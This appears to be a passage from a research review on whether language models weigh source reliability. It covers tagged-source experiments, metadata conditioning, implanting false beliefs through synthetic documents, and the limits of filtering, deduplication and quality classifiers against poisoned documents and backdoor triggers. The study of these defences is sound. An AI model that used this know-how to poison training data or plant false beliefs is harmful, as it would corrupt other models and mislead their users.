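Krasheninnikov and colleagues used two random six-character strings, called tags, to stand for sources, because the model could already have associations with any real source. They chose 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with random aliases. Each statement consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, so "hqzvut xyz Cleopatra" would mean that the source hqzvut identifies xyz as Cleopatra. Separate documents contained questions and answers about each alias, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality.

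In the first stage of fine-tuning, one tag was always right and the other always wrong. Each tag introduced aliases for about 1,000 people. For example, when the reliable tag introduced xyz as an alias for Cleopatra, the answers to questions about xyz were true of Cleopatra, so a model that relied on the tag could predict them better. When the unreliable tag introduced an alias, the answers never fit the person named. In the second stage, each tag introduced aliases for about 320 new people, without any questions.

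| Stage | Statement | Answer in the training text | Does it fit the person named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reliable tag | hqzvut xyz Cleopatra | xyz was a queen | Yes |
| 1, unreliable tag | mbrwok abc Socrates | abc lived in the UK | No |
| 2, reliable tag | hqzvut bgn Darwin | None | – |
| 2, unreliable tag | mbrwok qwe Curie | None | – |

The researchers then asked the model about bgn and qwe, and counted an answer as correct if it was true of Darwin or Curie. The model, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, did better on people introduced by the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically clear over 20 runs with different random strings. Only the first stage could have caused it, because nothing else distinguished the two tags. The second stage contained no questions to predict, so it gave the model no reward for treating the tags differently.

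The tag could even outweigh the evidence about a particular claim. In another version, each tag had the opposite reliability for 5% of the people in the first stage. When asked who an alias was, the model was more likely to repeat a false statement from the mostly reliable tag than a true one from the mostly unreliable tag. A careful reasoner would have noticed that several answers contradicted the false statement and rejected it despite its tag.

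The second stage also included statements with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on people introduced by this unknown tag than on those introduced by the trusted one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. The first stage may have mainly taught the model to discount the untrusted tag, but that wouldn't explain why the unknown tag did better than the trusted one. When they combined both stages into a single training run, the model did better with the trusted tag than with the unknown one.

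### When the effect appears

Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. Smaller models may have learned too little about Socrates to detect that the answers about abc don't fit him. An experiment that required no knowledge of history supports this explanation. The researchers trained a far smaller model from scratch on aliases for the numbers 0 to 99 and questions about whether an alias's number was in a list, and a weak effect appeared.

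In the number puzzles, a source's reliability stopped mattering when the model trained on more questions about each alias. It could then answer nearly everything from those questions alone, and even statements with the reliable tag no longer helped. If the same holds in pretraining, a source's reliability should matter most for facts that few other documents mention.

The effect also depended on word order, appearing reliably only when the person's name came last, as in "hqzvut xyz Cleopatra". This fits a known weakness called the reversal curse, in which models that learn "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". If a statement puts Cleopatra before xyz, the model learns to go from the name to the alias, but the test questions start from the alias.

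Larger batches weakened the effect. A batch is the group of documents the training program processes before each parameter update. When a batch contained essentially the whole dataset, the effect disappeared, but the model's answers were also worse overall, so the cause is uncertain.

The effect also appeared with questions about books and films, in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and in a network that classified images of digits. So it doesn't seem to depend on one model or dataset. But all the datasets were artificial, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues left it to future work to test the effect on the kind of text that real language models learn from.

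### Two possible mechanisms

The first proposed mechanism is gradient alignment. The gradient of a document's loss shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. Suppose the training program takes a small step of size η on the statement "hqzvut bgn Darwin". The loss on a question about bgn then changes by approximately

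−η × (gradient of the statement · gradient of the question),

where the dot stands for the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If they are well aligned, learning the statement also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn to predict the statement without getting any better at the question.

After the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new statements, the researchers found that gradients for statements with the reliable tag were more closely aligned with those for the matching questions than gradients for statements with the unreliable tag were. This explains how a model could predict both tags' statements equally well but use only one tag's statements in its answers, though not why the difference in alignment arose. One possible cause is the known tendency of small-batch training to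 favour parameters for which different batches produce similar gradients. The effect was weaker with large batches, which fits this explanation, but accuracy also fell generally, which makes the evidence hard to interpret.

Under the second proposal, selective retrieval, the model might store statements from the two tags in different places and learn in the first stage to retrieve only those with the reliable tag when answering. New statements would be stored in the same places according to their tags, so the model would use only the reliable ones.

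If the model looked up an alias's tag when answering, its internal activity should reveal the tag. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to identify which tag had introduced each alias. The probe did no better than guessing with the standard word order, but it succeeded when the alias came before the tag, so the method can work. The failure is only moderate evidence, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a complicated form, and a model might still use the trusted store without encoding where an alias came from.

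If the probe's result is correct, the source affected what the model learned but left no easily readable record. Nadarevic and Erdfelder reached a similar conclusion about people who knew in advance which speakers were reliable.

### Two invented news outlets

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from a source that is right only some of the time. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of each chatbot's task. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions that named no outlet, each matching one of the two reports. They varied how often these unattributed descriptions matched TechNews, then asked GPT-3 to describe the other 20 chatbots.

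When TechNews had been right about 100%, 90% or 75% of the 40 chatbots, the model gave TechNews's version for the other chatbots 98%, 100% and 92% of the time, respectively. When the two outlets had been right equally often, it gave TechNews's version 60% of the time. If TechNews was right about 30 of the 40, the Beta calculation estimates its accuracy at 74%. Someone who has to give a single answer should still choose TechNews every time, and the model came close to doing so. The experiment does not show whether the model was less confident when TechNews had a worse record.

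The test required only recall, and early experiments in which the model had to behave like the chatbot were inconclusive. The unlabelled descriptions were also both the evidence about the outlets and the pattern for the answers, so the model may have learned which outlet's claims tend to appear without a label, though reliability can mean little more than that within a training set. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes this result and the one with random tags as inference to the best explanation, in which the model infers that one source is reliable because that would explain why other documents agree with it.

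### Newspapers, novels and majorities

According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, pretraining text mostly comes without information about its source, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Li and colleagues tested whether style affects what a model learns. They wrote two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people, in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel. After fine-tuning Llama 2 on both versions, they checked which version's facts the model assigned a higher probability.

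The model favoured facts from newspapers over those from novels 63.9% of the time, and over those from social media posts 60.7% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled biographies over misspelled ones 59.5% of the time. It favoured newspapers and scientific reports about equally. The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the researchers phrased the test statements like a novel, so the wording of the test did not cause it. Larger models preferred newspapers over social media more strongly.

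These preferences probably came from pretraining, in which newspapers agree with other documents more often than novels do. To test this, the researchers put the names of invented newspapers, divided into two groups, in front of some biographies and added unlabelled biographies that supported one group or the other. When both groups had equal support, the model had no preference. The more support one group had, the more the model favoured that group's claims about other people, for whom there was no supporting text.

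The model could also learn a less obvious cue. In one version, all the biographies came from the same invented newspaper, and each biography's group depended on whether its volume number was above or below 1,000. The model still learned to prefer the better-supported group.

The preference for newspaper style was easy to change. It disappeared when the fine-tuning data supported newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supporting biographies agreed with the novels. A model could therefore correct a mistaken preference if it received better evidence. But because reliability in these experiments meant agreeing with the majority, documents that agree with one another could also teach it to prefer a bad source.

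How often a claim appears affects what models learn, even when nothing indicates its source. In Krestnikov's mathematical experiments, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when false solutions that followed one consistent rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, and in 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20.

Random errors had less influence than their number would suggest. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct one 20% of the probability, but Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%. Errors that varied could also remove this advantage if they followed a pattern. In larger models, of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was about 55% when the errors were random, but only about 44% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. The models may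 have moved towards the false answers or just become less sure of the right one.

### Kinds of author

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models group authors into kinds, or personas. Authors who tend to be truthful also share other features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model that recognises these features could expect an unfamiliar author with the same features to be truthful too. It would then learn about sources faster than if it had to judge each one separately.

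The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant model, on truthful answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Its share of truthful answers to questions on unrelated subjects rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automated judge. Training on untruthful answers lowered the share to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. The training examples did not contain the facts needed for the unrelated questions, so the model had probably shifted towards imitating a more truthful kind of author. But many of the questions contained a false assumption, so the model could also have improved by learning to answer "no" more often. On a second set of misconceptions, human judges found a rise of only five percentage points, from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

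Joshi and colleagues found more direct evidence in an experiment with artificial arithmetic. They gave each operation a true meaning and a false one, so that an operation on 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. They trained small models on equations labelled with their author's name. Some authors were usually right about every operation, and others were usually wrong. The models then had to predict how further authors would use an operation, having seen those authors' equations only for other operations. They predicted the true meaning for authors who had been right before and the false meaning for those who had been wrong.

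This failed when no group of authors was right about everything. The model then predicted that an author who had been right about three operations would be wrong about the fourth, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about it. Judging an author by their resemblance to other authors therefore works only if truthful authors have something in common. The labels also made the task easier than it would be with real text.

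Personas concern which author a model imitates when it writes, and the tag experiments concern how much it learns from a document, but the two may be connected. If models group authors by style, that would explain how the reliability of real newspapers could help a model learn an invented person's biography.

### Tens of thousands of agreeing documents

The strongest evidence against source-sensitive learning comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, or further training on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach models false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true, and a language model planned, wrote and revised 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and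 academic papers. The researchers then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

In most cases the model did more than repeat the claim. It used the false temperature when writing a program for a smart oven and defended it in a debate with another model. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false lowered its belief only slightly. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 models in this way, with 10,000 documents for each false fact. Their beliefs resisted argument better than beliefs from a prompt, even when the researchers had trained a model specifically to accept facts from its prompt.

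To test whether the credibility of sources affects belief, Slocum and colleagues rewrote the finished documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known, respected people and institutions, another to invented but believable ones, and a third removed affiliations and other signs of authority. The model believed the claims equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have been the reason.

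Even obvious signs that a document was fake mattered little. Some early documents had unfilled placeholders where a name should have been, and making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them state the claim directly and consistently.

The number of documents mattered more. The researchers tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 (1 to 5 million tokens, at about 500 tokens per document). For the more plausible claims, repeating far fewer distinct documents didn't weaken belief, so copies seem to have affected the model almost as much as new reports. For one highly implausible claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

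Variety made little difference to direct answers but greatly improved the model's use of a claim in other tasks. This may help explain why Tian and Rizoiu's models gave false capitals in direct answers far more often than they acted on them.

Plausibility was a good predictor of how strongly the model believed a claim after training. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. Across 24 claims, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in belief after training on most tests (r² of nearly 0.6). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief less well, so the model's probabilities contained information that its ratings did not.

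Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were also weaker. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. Models therefore have some protection against false documents, but in this experiment it came from what they already knew, not from cited authorities.

### How both results could be true

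The results may differ because of what the training data showed about each source, but no single experiment has compared the conditions directly.

| Experiment | Did the new training data show which source was right? | Did its documents disagree about the tested claims? | Did the source matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues: random tags | Yes | No | Slightly |
| Berglund and colleagues: news outlets | Yes | Yes | Strongly |
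| Li and colleagues: invented newspapers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues: writing styles | No | Yes | Moderately |
| Slocum and colleagues: people and institutions | No | No | No |

In the experiments with tags and news outlets, knowing the source helped the model predict other text. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, whichever source they cited, so the model had nothing useful to learn from the names. Any preference for respected institutions would have had to come from pretraining. The results on writing style show that such preferences exist, but those biographies contradicted each other, so the model had to favour one version. A source may matter when the training data shows its track record or when documents conflict, and neither was true in Slocum and colleagues' 2025 experiment.

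The number of documents could also have hidden an effect. Suppose a careful reasoner puts the odds against a claim at a million to one and treats every document as an independent report. Seven reports from sources with 90% accuracy would make the claim more likely than not, and so would 35 from sources with 60% accuracy. After 40,000 reports, the difference between good and mediocre sources would be invisible. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, so belief had room to fall.

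The position of the source may also matter. The random tags and invented newspapers' names came at the start of the text, before the claim. When Li and colleagues moved the newspapers' names to the end, the model no longer represented the two groups of newspapers differently. In the 2025 experiment, the institutions' names appeared within the documents, which all began with the same marker, so the model may have processed them as if they came from a single source. Ordinary web text also seldom starts with a clear source label unless a developer adds one.

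A better test would first train a model on documents in which one group of institutions is usually right and another is usually wrong, giving the groups different track records. The researchers would then teach separate copies of the model the same new claim, citing only one group in each copy's documents. They would need about 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, so that the model only partly believes the claim. If the hypothesis is correct, the model should believe the claim more when it comes from the group with the better record. If both copies believe it equally, the effect found with random tags probably doesn't extend to realistic documents.

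## What changes when training documents say where they come from?

Developers usually know which web address a page came from, so they can put a source label such as en.wikipedia.org at the top. They can also add a quality label with a judge's rating of the document, such as "high" or "low". Researchers call training on labelled documents "metadata conditioning". Metadata is information about a document that isn't part of its text.

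### How a label changes the objective

For a document made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, with the label m in front, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

This is ordinary next-token training, except that m comes before the text the model predicts. Developers often leave the label's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to use the label without having to predict it.

Source labels let a model keep a separate expectation for each source. If an encyclopedia gives a figure of 11 billion and an identically worded forum post gives 9.5 billion, a model trained without labels can do no better than give each figure a probability of 50%, for a total loss of 1.39. When each text follows its source's address, the model can give 99% to the figure that source uses, which reduces the total loss to 0.02.

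A user's question normally comes without a label. An ideal predictor would then average over the sources the text might have come from:

P(answer | question) = Σₘ P(m | question) × P(answer | m, question).

If the question seems nine times as likely to come from an encyclopedia as from a forum, the answer "11 billion" gets a probability of about 89%. The weights on the two sources depend on which kind of document the question resembles, not directly on accuracy. A model that always sees labels in training also gets little practice at working out these weights, because the label already identifies the source.

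Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trace the method to CTRL, a 2019 model by Keskar and colleagues. Each of CTRL's training documents began with a control code, such as the domain the text came from, and a user could choose a style by starting the prompt with its code. In 2023 Korbak and colleagues labelled pretraining documents with scores from a reward model, a program that predicts how much people would like a text. Starting a prompt with a high score then produced text that people were more likely to prefer.

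Both projects used labels to control what a model writes. Khalifa and colleagues (2024) instead added an identifier to the end of each document to help a model identify where it had learned something. More recently, researchers have studied whether labels also help a model learn.

### One token against seven-eighths junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store when most of its training text is useless. They generated biographies of invented people with randomly chosen birthdays, universities and employers. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

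The researchers then added junk biographies, which made up seven-eighths of the training text. Their subjects were drawn from a pool of 100 million people, so many that the model could learn almost nothing about any of them. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the model stored as little as one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. For a model with 100 million parameters, that would mean about 5 million bits instead of 100 million. Longer training recovered much of the loss. After each useful fact had appeared 300 times, the model stored a third as much as the junk-free model had after 100 appearances, and after 1,000 it was still slightly behind.

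Adding one special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With the token and 300 encounters, the model matched the junk-free result. The model could learn that the token marked valuable text without being told, because the facts that followed it recurred often and other facts rarely did.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which web domains are rich in high-quality knowledge and learn more from them. But "high-quality" in their experiment meant only that the facts recurred. The junk was as true as the useful text and never contradicted it. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did no harm, even without source labels. The damage therefore came from a constant supply of new facts that appeared too rarely for the model to learn.

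### Web addresses as labels

Gao and colleagues tested labels on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, each document began with its web domain. For the last 10%, which they called the cooldown, the documents had no labels, so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for the same training without labels. Without labels, the model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so labels reduced the data needed by a third. Each result comes from a single training run, but labels also helped at other model sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on two other datasets.

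Without the cooldown, a model that saw labels throughout training scored only 50.3% when tested without them. Spreading the unlabelled documents evenly through training, instead of saving them for the end, worked almost as well as the cooldown, at 56.4%.

When the researchers replaced each address with its own random string, the average was still 56.7%, so the gain did not depend on the model recognising reputable names. Short topic labels, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%, and labels that kept only the end of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2%.

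Gao and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may learn which groups of documents are useful and give them priority, or it may become better at organising what it learns without judging any group's quality. The random strings do not settle which explanation is right, because a model can learn what kind of text follows a meaningless string, as the fine-tuning experiments with random tags showed. The topic labels fit the second explanation better, since a topic reveals little about who wrote a page or how careful they were.

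Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, also found that web addresses speed up learning. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and labelled a random 90% of the documents. With full web addresses as labels, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But Gao and colleagues' method, with labels first and a cooldown at the end, brought no improvement in their tests. They suggest that differences in data, models and testing software may explain this.

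Training with addresses also helped more when the test included solved examples. With five examples before each question, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8%, against 46.7% for ordinary training. Without examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Gao and colleagues used five examples in their main tests too.

### Why short prompts can suffer

An experiment with artificial languages suggests why the examples matter. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined the grammar. Half of the training strings began with a label that revealed some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave the trained models the beginning of a new, unlabeled string and checked whether the models completed it grammatically.

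| Choices the label revealed in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when given an opening of only five symbols. Their internal activity at that point predicted the grammar no better than chance, while the model trained without labels had already begun to infer it. With longer openings, the models trained with labels matched the model trained without them or did slightly better.

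In the formula for unlabelled questions, these models predicted well for each grammar but were poor at inferring which grammar they were in. Training with labels lowered the average loss only when the test included labels too. Real web pages are a less extreme case, and Fan and colleagues found that training with addresses did no harm on prompts without examples. But their address-trained model improved only when it had more text from which to infer the kind of document, which fits the same explanation.

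### Do quality labels help?

Fan and colleagues also labelled documents with a quality score. A classifier trained on ratings by the language model Llama 3 had scored each page's educational value from 0 to 5. These labels did not speed up learning. Adding them to the web addresses removed the addresses' benefit, and the average fell to 46.1%, below the average for ordinary training.

A year later, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), at the chipmaker NVIDIA and several universities, reported in *Introspective X Training* that quality labels produced a large improvement. In their method, a language model reads each document before training and rates its writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and density, and efficiency. It also gives an overall score, which becomes one of five labels from "low" to "high". The researchers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch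 on about 106 billion tokens, labelling only the specialised mathematics and code, about 15% of the text. With the labels, the model's average score on eight tests rose from 43.1% to 48.7%.

The next table compares average scores from the three studies. Each study used its own set of tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study and label | Ordinary training | Trained with labels, tested without | Trained and tested with labels |
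|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: web domain | 55.7% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| Fan and colleagues: full web address | 46.7% | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| Fan and colleagues: topic and format | 46.7% | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| Fan and colleagues: quality score | 46.7% | 46.6% | 47.0% |
| Cui and colleagues: quality label | 43.1% | – | 48.7% |

The most obvious difference is that Cui and colleagues used labels in their test prompts. In a related experiment, where they continued training an existing model, their method did about as well as ordinary training when they left the label out. But this difference cannot be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues' model improved only to 47.0% when they put the top quality score in their test prompts.

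The subjects of the tests probably matter more. Cui and colleagues' average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% on the four mathematics and coding tests, but only from 45.9% to 47.3% on the four tests of general knowledge and reading. Fan and colleagues used no mathematics or coding tests. The two studies shared only two tests, and on one of them, a set of difficult school science questions, quality labels lowered the score in both studies.

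The FineWeb-Edu pages also varied less in quality because they had all already passed a filter for educational value, so there were few differences for the scores to capture. Similarly, when Cui and colleagues applied their method to fine-tuning examples that developers had already selected carefully, the labels raised the average by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. They also report that the judge's ratings were noisier on general web pages than on mathematics and code.

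The studies also used different judges and model sizes, and neither study varied one factor at a time. The results are consistent with quality labels helping when documents differ widely in quality, the judge can detect the difference, and the model is prompted for the better kind at test time. A small classifier's score gives a model much less information when the text is already good.

Cui and colleagues also tried replacing the five one-word labels with critiques of one or two sentences, which can explain what is wrong with a document. On a similar mixture of data, the critiques raised the average score from 53.1% to 55.7%, although the score on one of the two mathematics tests fell.

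### Labelling or filtering

A developer who can rate documents could also delete the bad ones. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, this would have worked better than labelling. After one-eighth as much training, a model that read only the useful biographies stored twice as much useful knowledge as one that also read the junk with labels in place.

However, the researchers knew exactly which documents were useful, whereas real judges make mistakes. The model can still learn from a good page that a judge wrongly gives a low label, but it never sees one that a filter wrongly rejects.

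Gao and colleagues also compared labels with filtering. A model trained on the 70% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest averaged 56.0%, compared with 56.7% for web domains and 55.7% for ordinary training. This is weak evidence against filtering, because developers had already used the same classifier to select the dataset, removing the worst pages. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels and filtering work well together, since filtering a second time brought little further benefit. They do not claim that labels are generally better. Web addresses also take almost no work to add, while a classifier has to be run on every document.

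The Chinese company StepFun both filters and labels its training documents. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters that the company trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. StepFun first used six classifiers to sort web pages into five levels of quality and discarded the lowest two. It then gave each training document a readable label with its type (such as book, paper or web page), language, subject and source.

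StepFun trained its model to predict the label as well as the document for about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, which adds the term −log P(m) to the loss. It then dropped this term, assuming that the model had learned to use the labels and could focus on predicting the text. Gao and colleagues had found in early experiments that predicting the labels slightly hurt performance, whereas Cui and colleagues kept the term throughout pretraining. StepFun reports no comparison with a model trained without labels, so its work shows that the method is practical at this scale but not how much it helped. The stated purpose was to make training more efficient by reducing the model's uncertainty about what comes next, not to protect it against false claims.

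Filtering out a false document keeps its claim out of the model. If the document is instead kept and labelled with its source, the model learns to predict the claim whenever that label appears, so the claim is still somewhere in its parameters.

### Better use of capacity, or disbelief?

Most of the evidence suggests that labels help models use their capacity better. The junk in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment was true but unlearnable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, random strings and topics worked about as well as real addresses, although a topic doesn't show whether a document is accurate. All these studies found gains mainly on tests of general ability, and none checked whether a model rejected a particular false claim because of its source.

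One of Gao and colleagues' ten tests comes closer, because it asks about common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2% with ordinary training to 38.5% with web domain labels on the documents. But training an ordinary model on more data also raised the score to 37.8%, so the labels may have helped mainly by making the model more capable in general.

The best sign that models associate sources with accuracy comes from changing the web address in the prompt. Given no solved examples, Gao and colleagues' model answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly with no address in the prompt, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster, and 53.6% with 4chan's. Three other tests showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

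But this still isn't disbelief. The model gave worse answers after 4chan's address, as if it were continuing a post there, whereas a model that disbelieved 4chan would give its best answer whatever the address. Joshi and colleagues' personas offer a natural explanation, since an address may indicate which kind of author to imitate. The invented address factquizmaster.com also improved the answers, although it had no track record. The model must have responded to the words in the name, which is a concern if labels can be forged.

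The effect Allen-Zhu and Li found could even help a propagandist. Their model learned more from the marked documents because the same facts recurred in them. When a campaign repeats a false claim across thousands of pages, learning that claim likewise helps the model predict the campaign's other pages. If accurate pages on the subject are rare, a label identifying the campaign's websites could lead the model to learn more from them.

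### Does a claim stay behind its label?

Labels could still protect a model if it repeated false claims only after the labels they came with. It would then give the forum's budget figure only after the forum's address. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026) partly tests this, although its purpose was to create false beliefs. The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 500,000 documents that treated some 1,000 claims, mostly false, as true. Each document followed a tag that stated its claim. They wanted the model to accept the claim when the tag was present and to behave normally otherwise.

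Training on tagged documents alone did not limit the beliefs to prompts with the tag. Models trained this way scored at most 0.57 for belief with the tag, but between 0.56 and 0.77 without it. To limit the beliefs, the researchers had to mix in ordinary questions with the original model's answers, some with no tag and others with an empty or irrelevant one. They also needed a low learning rate, which makes smaller parameter changes at each step. At two and four times that rate, belief with the tag was no stronger, but the model also began to believe the claims without it.

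Even training with tags had side effects. When the researchers asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real, the original model gave an average probability of 0.8%. The model trained with tags gave 11.6%, and models that had each learned one false fact without tags gave 34.3%. The tags may have prevented much of the increase seen without them, but the added ordinary questions could also explain the difference.

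A web address would probably be less effective than these tags at tying a claim to its source. The tag contained the claim, so the model could read it there without having to remember it. An address doesn't contain the claims on its pages, so the model has to store the claim in its parameters and retrieve it only after the right address.

The cooldown is meant to make what the model learned from labelled documents available without labels, and the rise from 50.3% to 56.7% shows that it works. A further problem is that it may do the same for false claims. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but there is no obvious reason why it would work only for true ones. A safer cooldown might use only documents from trusted sources, so that the model would not practise answering without a label from unreliable text.

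### Labels and poisoned documents

None of these experiments included poisoned documents hidden among the labelled ones, so they don't show how well labels would protect against an attack. The study with tags comes closest, because its documents contained deliberate falsehoods. But the researchers knew which documents were false and tagged them accordingly, which a developer facing a real attack could not do.

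If a developer managed to label every poisoned document as low quality, a backdoor learned from those documents might appear only when the prompt contained both the trigger and the low label, which would make it almost harmless. Or it might appear after the trigger alone, because no other training text follows the trigger with a different response. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model with 600 million parameters, so researchers could test this at a fairly small scale. They could label the same documents "low" in one training run and "high" in another, then try the trigger without any label, both before and after a cooldown.

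Poisoned documents are harder to label correctly. If the label is a web address, a comment planted under an article on a respected site, as in the attack Graf and colleagues studied, gets the same label as the article. A quality judge examines each document separately, so it could in principle detect the comment. Cui and colleagues ask theirs to consider whether all the claims are correct, but the judge is itself a language model and can detect a false budget figure only if it has already learned the true one.

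## How far do filtering, weighting and poisoning defences go?

Before training a model, developers decide which of the web pages they collected to discard and how many times to train on the rest.

### How a web-data pipeline works

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and Dolma 3, the open dataset they were trained on. Graf and colleagues tested Dolma 3's filters on planted comments. Most of the dataset's text comes from Common Crawl, and the table shows how many web pages were left after each processing step.

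| Step | What it removes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | – | 252.6 billion |
| Blocklists and rules | Spam and adult sites, very short or long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact duplicates | Pages with identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Near duplicates | Pages that differ only in details such as headers | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages | Long passages that occur many times | 9.7 billion |

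About 96% of the pages were removed before any program rated the quality of the writing. Length limits removed 40.4% of the original pages, and symbol limits removed 22.1%. The blocklist of web addresses, the only step that considered who published a page, removed 0.9%.

A blocklist works like a bad reputation, because it rejects everything from a source that has published bad material before. But Dolma 3's list covers sites with spam and adult content, not inaccurate ones, and no list can include a site that nobody has noticed yet.

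Rules can also remove good pages. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a standard set of rules would have discarded 80 to 88% of the mathematics, code and science text that the company kept from the web, presumably because formulas and code fail rules written for ordinary prose. Reflection AI therefore used separate rules for each subject. Not counting pages in other languages, the company started with 111 trillion tokens of text. Removing near duplicates cut this by 52.6%, rules cut the remainder by 63.0%, and classifiers then halved what was left, to 9.7 trillion.

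### Removing copies

To find exact copies, a program computes a hash of each page, a short string that almost certainly differs if the text differs. To find near copies, it compares short sequences of words. If two pages have 100 distinct sequences each and share 90, they have 110 distinct sequences in total, so their similarity is 90/110, or 82%. The filter for scientific PDFs in Dolma 3 was meant to remove documents that were at least 75% similar to another.

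Among near-identical web pages, the pipeline keeps the one that Common Crawl collected most recently. If two copies of an article differ only in the figure they give for an agency's budget, the pipeline keeps the figure from the more recently collected copy, whether or not it is correct.

Removing copies protects a model from counting several reports with one origin as separate evidence, a mistake many adults make. But duplicate removal compares only wording, while a careful reader would ask where each report's information came from. If a propagandist uses a language model to write a false claim in a thousand different ways, all thousand versions can stay in the dataset.

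Removing duplicates also discards some useful evidence. *Olmo 3* cites earlier findings that pages with many copies tend to be slightly higher in quality, perhaps because people copy what they find useful. Its developers accepted this loss so that they could later choose which pages to repeat.

### What a quality classifier responds to

A small program called a quality classifier then scores each remaining page. Developers usually train the classifier to distinguish a reference set of good text from ordinary web pages. Dolma 3's reference set consisted of instructions with answers, chatbot conversations, and explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

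Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show what the score of an ideal classifier of this kind would be:

score(x) = p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_web(x)],

where p_ref(x) is the probability of page x in the reference set and p_web(x) is its probability among ordinary web pages. A page that is three times as probable in the reference set gets a score of 0.75. Now take two well-written articles about the agency that are identical except that one gives the budget as 11 billion and the other as 9.5 billion. Unless the reference set happens to discuss this budget, both articles are about equally probable in each collection, so they get almost the same score. A fluent falsehood passes because nothing about its style gives it away.

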